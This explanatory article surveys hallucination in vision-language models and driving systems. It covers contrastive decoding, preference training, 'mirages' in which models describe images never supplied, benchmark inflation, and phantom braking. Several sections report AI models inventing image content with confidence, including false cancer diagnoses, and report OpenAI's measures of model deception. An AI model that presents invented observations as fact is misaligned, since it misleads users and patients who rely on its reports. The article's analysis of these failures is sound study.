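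These figures also show how much scores depend on the choice of questions. Qwen2.5-VL recognised 94% of present objects in HalluScope but only 65% in the POPE test by Xia and colleagues. HalluScope uses present objects that are closely associated with the scene, which probably makes them easier to recognise.

### When common sense overrides the image

Even a neutral question can have an answer that seems obvious without the picture. When Ren and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 an image of Snow White with six dwarfs, it gave the number of dwarfs as "seven", just as it did with no image.

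In *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, Chen, Hu and Luo (2026) tested two larger models, Qwen3-VL (32 billion parameters) and LLaVA-1.6 (34 billion), on pairs of images, such as a dog with one head and a dog with two. The question and possible answers were the same for both images in a pair. When a model answered wrongly about the unusual image, it usually chose the answer it preferred when given no image. This pattern was strongest for questions about counting and about relations between objects.

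Of these errors, reporting a seventh dwarf is a hallucination because it adds something to the scene, while reporting one head on a two-headed dog is closer to a miss. The same mechanism can produce both, depending on whether the picture contains less or more than people would expect.

The language prior is also useful. Nearly all dogs have one head, so "one" is by far the best guess when a photograph is blurred. Simply weakening the prior would correct some answers about strange pictures but introduce errors in others about ordinary ones.

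### Subtracting the language prior

Contrastive decoding tries to remove the influence of the prior without retraining the model. The program runs the model twice for each token, once normally and once with the image removed or damaged, and combines the scores:

new score = (1 + a) × score with the image − a × score without it

Here *a* sets the strength of the correction. The table applies the formula to the fork example with *a* = 1.

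| Token | With the image | Without the image | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2 × 2.2 − 2.6 = 1.8 |
| cup | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.8 = 3.2 |

The image raised the score for "cup" and lowered the score for "fork", so "cup" now scores higher. If these are the only options, the probability of "fork" falls from 55% to 20%.

The formula can also give a high score to a nonsensical token. If "saxophone" scores −2 with the image and −8 without it, its new score is −4 + 8 = 4, which is higher than the score for "cup". Many versions therefore discard any token whose original probability is less than a set fraction, often a tenth, of the top token's. This plausibility rule removes "saxophone", which has only about 1.5% of the probability of "fork".

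The methods differ mainly in how they get the second set of scores. Ren and colleagues leave out the image, Ma and colleagues use a blank one, and Xia and colleagues use the shuffled one. Visual contrastive decoding, an earlier method, adds noise to the image. Another method keeps the image but adds a misleading instruction, such as telling the model it is a confused object detector.

### Why the gains may not be real

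Greedy decoding could account for almost all of the accuracy that contrastive decoding appears to add on POPE. Ren and colleagues used contrastive decoding to raise LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.1% on the random version with COCO images, and from 75.1% to 81.2% on the adversarial version with GQA images. Their baseline used sampling, which sometimes picks the less probable answer even when the model gives the right one a much higher probability. Yin and colleagues got 87.1% and 80.9% on the same two tests with plain greedy decoding, which needs no second run of the model, though the settings of the two studies may differ in other ways.

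The formula shows how this could happen. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model asked about a phone that isn't there gives "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%, so sampling produces the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. If the run without the image scores both answers equally, subtracting those scores leaves the gap between the answers unchanged, but the factor of 2 doubles it. The probability of "yes" drops to 0.9%, and most of the sampling errors disappear even though the model has no new information about the picture. The plausibility rule would also prevent these errors by discarding "yes", because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%.

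A second problem, which Yin and colleagues found even with greedy decoding as the baseline, is that visual contrastive decoding made LLaVA-1.5 say "yes" more often. On the random COCO version, the model had been saying "no" too often, so accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial GQA version, it already said "yes" too often, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible produced gains similar to those from contrastive decoding.

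The results of Xia and colleagues show the same ambiguity. Their method raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the adversarial COCO version from 80.8% to 83.9%. Calculated from the precision and recall, misses fell from 533 to 420, but hallucinations rose from 42 to 62. The model became better at finding objects, which is useful, but the method is meant to reduce hallucinations.

Bendre and colleagues extended the criticism to captions. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an absent object.

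| Model | Sampling | Visual contrastive decoding | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| InternVL3 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.2 | 28.8 | 22.8 |

In another test, random noise of about the same size replaced the subtraction, while the plausibility rule stayed in place. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned an absent object in 51.4% of captions, compared with 57.2% for the real method. The subtraction therefore seems to contribute nothing useful here.

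This doesn't show that every form of subtraction fails. Bendre and colleagues did not test the methods of Ren or Xia, and switching to greedy decoding can't explain the largest reported change in captions. Xia and colleagues cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an absent object from 55.6% to 18.6%. F1 fell from 72.2 to 70.7 even though a much larger share of the mentioned objects were real, so the captions covered fewer of the objects in the pictures. If F1 and CHAIR-I used the same counts, the captions mentioned about 7 fewer real objects and 9 or 10 fewer absent ones for every 100 real objects in the pictures.

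Subtraction can also help when a program applies it selectively. Chen and colleagues used features of the two sets of scores to estimate how strong the correction should be in each case, and changed the original answer only if the new one scored clearly higher. On multiple-choice questions about unusual images, accuracy rose by 7.8 percentage points for Qwen3-VL and 7.0 for LLaVA-1.6. On the matching ordinary images, accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 points. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it can't yet correct a caption.

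Other methods avoid the second run by changing how much the language model draws on each patch. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) increases the weight of patches that most of the model's attention heads agree on. An attention head determines which parts of the input the model uses for the next token. This method lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object from 53.0% to 20.4%, with an F1 of 76.4. The result is promising, but LLaVA-1.5 makes so many errors that improvements on it may not carry over to newer models.

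### Training the model to prefer accurate answers

Retraining changes the model itself, so it adds no work when someone uses it. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same question about an image. One answer fits the picture and the other contains a hallucination. For each answer, the training program calculates how much its probability has changed since training began:

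r = ln(new probability / original probability)

It then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty −ln σ(r<sub>good</sub> − r<sub>bad</sub>), where σ is the sigmoid function. The full version also multiplies the difference by a constant. Before training, both values of r are 0, so the penalty is 0.69. Suppose training raises the probability of "a plate and a cup" from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers that of "a plate and a fork" from 0.4 to 0.2. The values of r are then 0.41 and −0.69, and the penalty falls to 0.29.

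Khayatan and colleagues used a version of DPO that gives more weight to the pairs they estimate to be most informative. Their training pairs target questions that wrongly imply an object is in the image. They report that the trained model accepted fewer of these false assumptions, while its results on other tests of hallucination and general ability stayed the same or improved. This addresses the error more directly than contrastive decoding does, because the model trains on examples of the error it should avoid.

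If the accurate answers in the answer pairs are usually shorter or vaguer than the hallucinated ones, the model can reduce the penalty by learning to write vague descriptions such as "some items on a table". The penalty also depends only on the difference between the two values of r, so the accurate answer can become less probable as long as the hallucinated one drops further. Ma and colleagues mention another training method that teaches a model to end its description sooner. That should reduce hallucinations, but the shorter description would be less helpful to a person relying on it to find a fork.

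Xu and colleagues point out that preference training also requires many checked examples and a lot of computation. Khayatan and colleagues note that some earlier datasets depended on closed commercial models to find the hallucinations, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Any mistakes in those checks become part of the training.

Better general training may have reduced hallucinations more than any of these special methods. Without contrastive decoding, Qwen2.5-VL mentions an absent object in less than half as many captions as LLaVA-1.5, and it rejects false assumptions about ten times as often. It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the data, because the encoder and the language model also changed. Size alone seems to help little, at least among older models. Ren and colleagues found that the versions of LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters were both 83.3%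 accurate on the random COCO version of POPE.

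## Answers about images that were never supplied

A vision-language model can answer a question about an image it never received, because its language prior alone can produce a plausible answer. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mirage if the model describes visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. Unlike the invented fork in a caption, a mirage can't be checked against an input image. It can even be correct. If a chest X-ray fails to upload and the model calls it normal, the X-ray may well be normal.

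### Questions with the image removed

The Stanford team built a test called Phantom-0 from 200 questions, with ten in each of 20 categories ranging from medicine to art. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent each question without an image and didn't mention that one was missing. GPT-5 then checked the answers, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor showed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

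The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, as many evaluations do, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. With no image supplied, Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

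GPT-5 judged each answer without seeing the question, so a confident one-word answer such as "Spanish" would count as a mirage even though it describes nothing. The questions also assume that an image is present, as the one about the batter's cap does, which encourages a model to answer as if it were.

Asadi and colleagues accessed the models through programming interfaces (APIs), which companies use to build the models into other software. The same developers' chat apps more often reported that the image was missing, perhaps because of extra safeguards. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the apps' mirage rates to about the same level as the APIs'.

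### Invented diagnoses

To see what a model invents, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis. Each prompt claimed that an image was attached, but none was. The team did this 200 times for each of five image types: chest X-rays, brain MRIs, heart tracings (ECGs), pathology slides and photographs of moles.

"Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a false cancer diagnosis.

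This experiment covers only one model, and its prompt asks for a diagnosis, which may make the model more likely to report disease. Mirages can also be falsely reassuring. In one example from Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a missing chest X-ray and described it as normal.

### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training penalty, cross-entropy. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it. The difference between their average penalties is

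I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here Q is the question, V is the image and A is the answer. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer when only the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains when the image is also known.

Suppose the answer to a type of question is "yes" 90% of the time, and the image always shows which answer is correct. A model that ignores the image does best by giving "yes" a probability of 90%, for an average log loss of 0.33. A model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of 0. If "yes" is right 99% of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.06, so using the image does little to reduce the loss during training.

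Ordinary training data contain no questions with missing images. How a model responds to a missing image therefore doesn't affect its training penalty, so nothing teaches it to decline. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it then answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which could explain why the answers lean towards disease. This is plausible, but their proof assumes that the model substitutes the most likely image and doesn't show it.

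### Scoring well without looking

Mirages can also inflate the scores that developers use to show how well a model understands images. The mirage score measures this:

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is the first percentage divided by the second, or 71%. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks with questions about images, three medical and three general. The models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%.

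NDTV's *AI May Be Guessing X-Ray Results, Not Reading Them* mistakenly reported these percentages as accuracy. GPT-5.1 got less than half of the MicroVQA questions right without images. Lucky guesses raise the mirage score. With five options per question, random guessing gets 20% right, and dividing that by GPT-5.1's accuracy with images would give a mirage score of 33%. On a yes-or-no test where a model scores 75% with images, random guessing would give a mirage score of 67%.

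The team reports that accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy gained from images in every case, but its own figures do not quite support this. Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% of MicroVQA right without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a test of medical expertise, its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 77.8%, a gain of 39.9 points. The mismatch may be because the researchers used different runs for the two parts of the paper, but Gemini 3 Pro clearly used the images either way.

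Images also improve accuracy much more on some tests than on others. Ahmed and colleagues found that images added between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points to accuracy across ten domains, including chest X-rays and text in street scenes.

### A chest X-ray test without X-rays

*Mirage* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays. The training data included the questions and answers but not the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

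The wording of the questions and answers must therefore reveal many of the correct options. If the correct option were the most detailed one in 60% of questions, a program that always picked the most detailed option would score 60%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples lets a model learn many such patterns, including ones that no person would notice.

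The radiologists had no comparable chance to learn the patterns, so the comparison doesn't show who reads X-rays better. The text-only model would be useless in a hospital, where a new X-ray doesn't come with four answer options. The result shows that a high score on ReXVQA is not good evidence that a model can read X-rays, though it doesn't show that the frontier models ignored the images.

Marcus draws a much broader conclusion in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. He argues that many jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architecture and film editing, are probably safe until developers find entirely new techniques. But the study doesn't test those jobs, and Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

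### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, designers of visual tests often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. This method may miss many such questions. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when researchers told it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college subjects, telling it to guess lowered its score in 23 categories, raised it in 5 and made no difference in 2.

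The Stanford team suggests that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the test when it proceeds as if it had an image. In a related experiment, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, perhaps because the model had learned patterns from that benchmark in training.

The evidence for two ways of working is limited because the comparison tested only GPT-5.1, and the guessing prompt also asked for written reasons, which could itself have changed the answers. There is stronger support for the practical lesson that test designers should also try leaving the image out without telling the model.

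### Removing the questions that need no image

B-Clean, the team's proposed remedy, removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. The researchers then test all the models on the remaining questions with the images. The table shows each model's percent accuracy before and after cleaning.

| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
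|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three tests, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two. The swaps are weak evidence that one model interprets images better than the other, because the two differ by about 5 questions out of 428 on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and were nearly tied on MedXpertQA-MM to begin with. GPT-5.1's loss of its 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more meaningful.

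B-Clean also removes questions that do need the image. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right by luck on 49% of questions. Adding models to the comparison removes more questions, so scores from different comparisons aren't comparable. Asadi and colleagues accept that the results are only relative.

The cleaned set is also biased against models that rely on the text, because it contains only questions that every model got wrong without the image. A model that gave the same answers with the image would score zero. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The text may still have led it to wrong answers when it had the image, but the remaining questions may also be harder, and with only 240 of them, part of the gap could be chance.

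### Two possible failures inside the model

It is hard to tell from a model's answer whether it used the image it was given, since the text alone could have led to the same answer. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of image use in the internal calculations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers ran each question with and without its image. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like". If the model instead responded that the image was missing, they labelled the answer given with the image "non-mirage-like". They also reworded the questions slightly, and sometimes the label changed although the image and the meaning stayed the same. They used such pairs to train probes to predict the label from the model's internal activations, which reduced the risk that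 the probes would merely learn the topic.

On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, a basic probe was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 62% and 59% of the time. The probes did worse on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that "mirage" covers two failures. In one, which they call textual bias, the model answers from the wording and makes no use of visual information. In the other, a spurious image, it forms internal representations like those for a real image and answers from them. They think the second is more common on VQA-RAD, whose short questions give little away. Reading a question raised Ovis's probability for the correct answer about 3.3-fold on MMMU-Pro, but lowered it by about a third on VQA-RAD. (These are averages on a logarithmic scale.)

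If they are right, rewriting test questions to remove textual clues would have no effect on spurious images. But they present the split as a hypothesis, and one of their results counts against a simple version of it. If that version were true, training separate probes for questions that seemed to need an image and for those that didn't should have made the two failures easier to detect, but accuracy stayed around 60%.

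The labels are also uncertain. A model might correctly predict a normal X-ray without the image, then give the same answer with it. Because the two answers agree, the method would call the second one mirage-like even if the model had used the image.

### Seeing or remembering an illusion

A more direct test is to change the image so that the correct answer changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 27 classic visual illusions in a test called VI-Probe. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal discs look different in size because one is surrounded by large discs and the other by small ones. A model that has read about the illusion can answer "the same size" without comparing them. The researchers then changed the discs so that their sizes really did differ.

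They also made control images without the surrounding discs, to check whether the model could detect the difference at all. For each image they asked both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?", and counted a success only if both answers were right. The table shows the success rates in percent for four of the 15 models.

| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Control | Altered control |
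|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-5 detected the change in about half of the altered controls but almost never in the altered illusions. It must have used the image to recognise the illusion, but then seems to have given the textbook answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B mostly failed on the altered controls too, so its errors seem to come from poor vision rather than memorised answers.

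To compare models, Sun and colleagues divide the drop in success on the illusions by the drop on the controls. The ratio for GPT-5 is (91.7 − 4.5) / (96.6 − 52.2), or about 2, which they take as a sign that memory overrides vision. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.1 is about 1, which they interpret as competition between memory and vision. The second interpretation is less certain, because the illusion lowered Claude's success by about 21 points whether or not the image had been altered. The surrounding shapes may simply have made the comparison harder.

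Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its success on altered size illusions by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model can see the change once the prompt suppresses its memory. But a model that merely switched from always answering "the same" to always answering "different" would also show this pattern.

VI-Probe gives stronger evidence than a mirage score that a model can ignore an image it was given, because VI-Probe supplies the image and a correct answer depends on it. But famous illusions are an extreme case, since few ordinary photographs come with an answer that appeared many times in the model's training data.

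### Missing and mismatched images in practice

People rarely ask about an image without supplying one, and someone who forgot an attachment would often notice from the reply. The risk is greater when one program passes images to another, because an image can get lost and nobody reads the exchange. A wrong image, such as another patient's scan, may be more dangerous still because everything looks normal.

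In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 examples, some with blank or unrelated images, and found mirage rates between 57% and 75%. None of these studies measures how often images go missing in everyday use, so the rates do not show how many users receive a mirage.

Developers had measured the problem before the Stanford study appeared. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the images from questions about scientific charts and counted how often a model still tried to answer. GPT-5.1 did so about 34% of the time. Its successor, GPT-5.2, did so 54% of the time, and 89% when the prompt set strict output rules, such as giving only a whole number. OpenAI says the model prioritized following the format, which accounts for part of the rise but not the increase from 34% to 54% under the looser rules.

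Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of the model's rate of deception in real use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. Deception here includes fabricated facts and false claims about tools. A model can therefore become less deceptive overall while getting worse at noticing missing images.

The evidence on later models is less direct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more context in health conversations when information might be missing. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for "input hallucinations", which include inventing the content of missing inputs. Neither evaluation repeated Phantom-0, so they can't show whether newer models produce fewer mirages.

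### Checking the image and learning to decline

One safeguard is to check whether the image fits the question before releasing an answer. Miah and colleagues use CLIP to measure how well patches of the image match the question's text and how that match changes across layers. On its own, this check cut the mirage rate to 7.5%. It correctly classified 83.5% of inputs as related, unrelated, or blank or noisy.

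Another approach is to train the model on cases that ordinary data leave out. Ahmed and colleagues first trained the connector between the image encoder and the language model to match questions with the right images. They then trained the model on 3,000 questions, each paired with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. For the last three, the correct response was to decline to answer.

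Across ten base models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, and blank images no longer produced any mirages. On MMStar, a test the models had not trained on, the rate fell from 38% to 5%, and accuracy on questions with the right image stayed within one point. Training on general refusals did not have this effect, which supports the idea that models produce mirages partly because their training never includes missing images.

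Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's chest X-ray. These are difficult for people too. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images. A question like "Is the heart enlarged?" makes sense for any chest X-ray, so a model can't tell from the image alone that it belongs to another patient, and the hospital's software would have to check.

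The training also made models decline some valid images. Four training runs of the same model, differing only in their random starting point, produced versions that declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid images.

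## How driving systems brake for nothing and miss what is there

A moving car has to act on its software's output, whereas a vision-language model can decline to answer a question about an image. Several steps between the detector and the brakes can correct the detector's mistakes or add new ones, so they partly determine whether a wrong detection does harm.

### From a detection to the brakes

In its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes these steps for a test car that Uber was developing in 2018. The car had cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

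The first step is detection, which produces labelled objects from each camera frame or sensor scan. The second is tracking, which matches new detections with earlier ones. A single picture of a woman beside the road doesn't show whether she is walking, but two detections a second apart give her speed and direction.

Tracking can also remove some false detections. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a pedestrian in 5% of frames, at random. If the tracker accepts an object only after three detections in a row, the chance that any three consecutive frames produce a false pedestrian is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if the detector finds a real pedestrian in 80% of frames, it has only a 51% chance of finding her in all of the first three, so the car often reacts later. At 45 mph and ten frames per second, the car travels 6 metres in every three extra frames.

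Real errors are less random than this, because a shadow that resembles a pedestrian usually looks much the same in the next frame.

The third step is sensor fusion, which combines the sensors' data into one estimate of the scene. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of obstacles and each report an obstacle in 1% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent. The table shows the results of two simple rules.

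| Rule | Obstacles missed | False reports in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 10% | 1% |
| Accept a report from either sensor | 1% | 1.99% |
| Accept only what both sensors report | 19% | 0.01% |

A second sensor can therefore reduce either misses or false reports, but neither of these rules reduces both. Real fusion software is more flexible. Uber's, for example, prioritised some tracking methods over others and favoured the most recent observations.

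The fourth step predicts where each object will go, because the car may need to brake for a person walking towards the lane but not for a car parked beside the road. Finally, the software decides whether to brake, steer or carry on. Some newer systems, including Tesla's, use one large network trained to do most of this work, which makes it harder to tell which step went wrong.

### How sure a car should be before it brakes

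Let p be the probability that there is an obstacle in the car's path. C<sub>false</sub> is the cost of braking for nothing, and C<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of not braking for a real obstacle. If correct decisions cost nothing, braking has an average cost of (1 − p) × C<sub>false</sub>, and carrying on has an average cost of p × C<sub>miss</sub>. Braking is the better choice when

p × C<sub>miss</sub> > (1 − p) × C<sub>false</sub>

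which rearranges to

p > C<sub>false</sub> / (C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

If missing an obstacle is 99 times as bad as a false stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. It will then brake in many situations where the road is probably clear. When the probability is just above 1%, about 99 of every 100 stops will be for nothing, but stopping is still the right decision.

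The harm from each kind of error depends on the situation. With a truck close behind, a false stop is more dangerous, and a miss might be only nine times as harmful as a false stop, which raises the threshold for braking to 10%. If nothing is there, slowing down gently does less harm than an emergency stop, so a car can reasonably do it on weaker evidence.

The next table uses invented numbers to show what happens when engineers lower the threshold without changing the detector. A fleet of cars meets 1,000 real obstacles and 100,000 harmless things that look a little like obstacles, such as shadows and plastic bags. A false stop carries a penalty of 1 and a miss carries a penalty of 99.

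| Threshold | Misses | False stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 500 | 5,450 |
| Medium | 10 | 3,000 | 3,990 |
| Low | 5 | 10,000 | 10,495 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium prevents 40 misses and adds 2,500 false stops, or about 63 for each miss prevented. That is worthwhile because a miss is as bad as 99 false stops. Lowering it from medium to low adds 1,400 false stops for each miss prevented, which is far too many.

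Tuning a driving system to miss fewer pedestrians makes it stop falsely more often, because the detector scores some shadows higher than some pedestrians. To reduce both errors, engineers need a better detector or more information about the scene. Waiting for another camera frame provides more information, but the car gets closer to whatever is ahead in the meantime.

The formula also requires p to be a real probability, and a network's confidence score may not be one. This is hard to check near the threshold. If a 1% rating is correct, only about 100 of every 10,000 situations with that rating will contain an obstacle, so engineers need an enormous amount of driving data to check it.

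### Phantom braking in Teslas

Drivers use the term "phantom braking" for a sudden slowdown with nothing in the way. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into phantom braking in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars covered by the inquiry.

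The regulator closed the inquiry four years later without requiring Tesla to do anything. Reuters covered the announcement on July 2 in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). According to the closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the inquiry by then included about 25,900 reports, nearly all from Tesla's own records, and none involved a crash or an injury.

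Drivers typically reported that while they were travelling at highway speed with cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving on, the car lost 10–20 mph over one to three seconds. Many said it happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. The inquiry did not concern automatic emergency braking, a separate system that sounds a warning when it acts.

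A slowdown of this size rarely causes a crash because the car behind usually has enough room. If its driver slows down in the same way after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. For a loss of 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) and a delay of 1.5 seconds, that is 10 metres. A car travelling two seconds behind at 70 mph has a gap of more than 60 metres, but a tailgating car might have less than 10. If the first car brakes from 45 mph to a stop, the same delay shrinks the gap by about 30 metres.

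The cause remains uncertain. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Complaints to the regulator began to rise that November. But they also rose around the time of a publicised recall, the opening of the inquiry and related news stories, which may have prompted more owners to report the problem.

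The later decline is equally hard to interpret. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 to address unexpected slowing, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 by the closing. The updates may explain the decline, but if publicity increased complaints in 2022, less publicity could also have reduced them later.

NHTSA closed the case partly because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", and stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists. The inquiry covered only two model years, so it gives no information about newer Teslas.

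It isn't known how many of these slowdowns were caused by hallucinations, because the regulator's closing document records what drivers saw and how the cars moved, but not what the software detected. Mistaking a shadow for a car would be a hallucination, but a car can also slow down because its software misjudges the path of a real vehicle in the next lane.

### Hyundai's recall

Hyundai's 2026 recall involved fewer reports but more harm. It covered more than 421,000 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles from the 2025 and 2026 model years, in which a fault in the front camera's software could trigger automatic emergency braking unnecessarily. Hyundai found 376 reports related to the system between October 2024 and April 2026. In four of them, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai, allegedly causing four injuries.

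Hyundai described the software as "conservatively tuned" to detect an impending frontal crash from measurements such as speed, the driver's actions and the distance to nearby vehicles. "Conservative" here seems to mean that the system has a low threshold and so reacts to weak evidence of danger. The remedy is a software update, so Hyundai evidently thinks it can correct the problem without replacing the camera. Hyundai's public description does not show whether the update changes the threshold, improves the detector or does both.

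The Hyundai recall involved about 0.9 reports for every 1,000 vehicles, compared with about 37 in the Tesla inquiry. These rates don't show which cars brake falsely more often, because the companies may collect reports differently, and the Tesla systems control the car for long periods while emergency braking acts only briefly. The Tesla inquiry ended without a recall despite having far more reports, while the Hyundai case, which included four crashes, led to one. These outcomes are consistent with judging false stops by the harm they cause, although Hyundai carried out its recall itself and NHTSA did not explain its Tesla decision by comparing the two cases.

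### A delay to the braking standard

US regulators want automatic emergency braking to prevent more crashes, which makes false stops a concern for every carmaker. A federal standard would require most new vehicles to have a system that operates at up to 90 mph and avoids hitting vehicles and pedestrians in tests at increasing speeds.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for major carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. The public had 60 days to comment on the proposal, although the announcement's title, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final.

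The regulator's main reason was that the technology had improved less than expected. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

High speed makes both kinds of error harder to avoid. A car's stopping distance is v² / 2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. Under hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and about 116 metres from 90 mph. At 90 mph it must therefore detect an obstacle from four times as far away, where the obstacle covers a sixteenth as many pixels. With less detail, a pedestrian and a post look more alike, and any threshold for braking will produce more misses, more false stops or both.

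### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Uber's test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct what the software did after that detection.

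The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The radar made the first detection in the table, and the lidar made the rest.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
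| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

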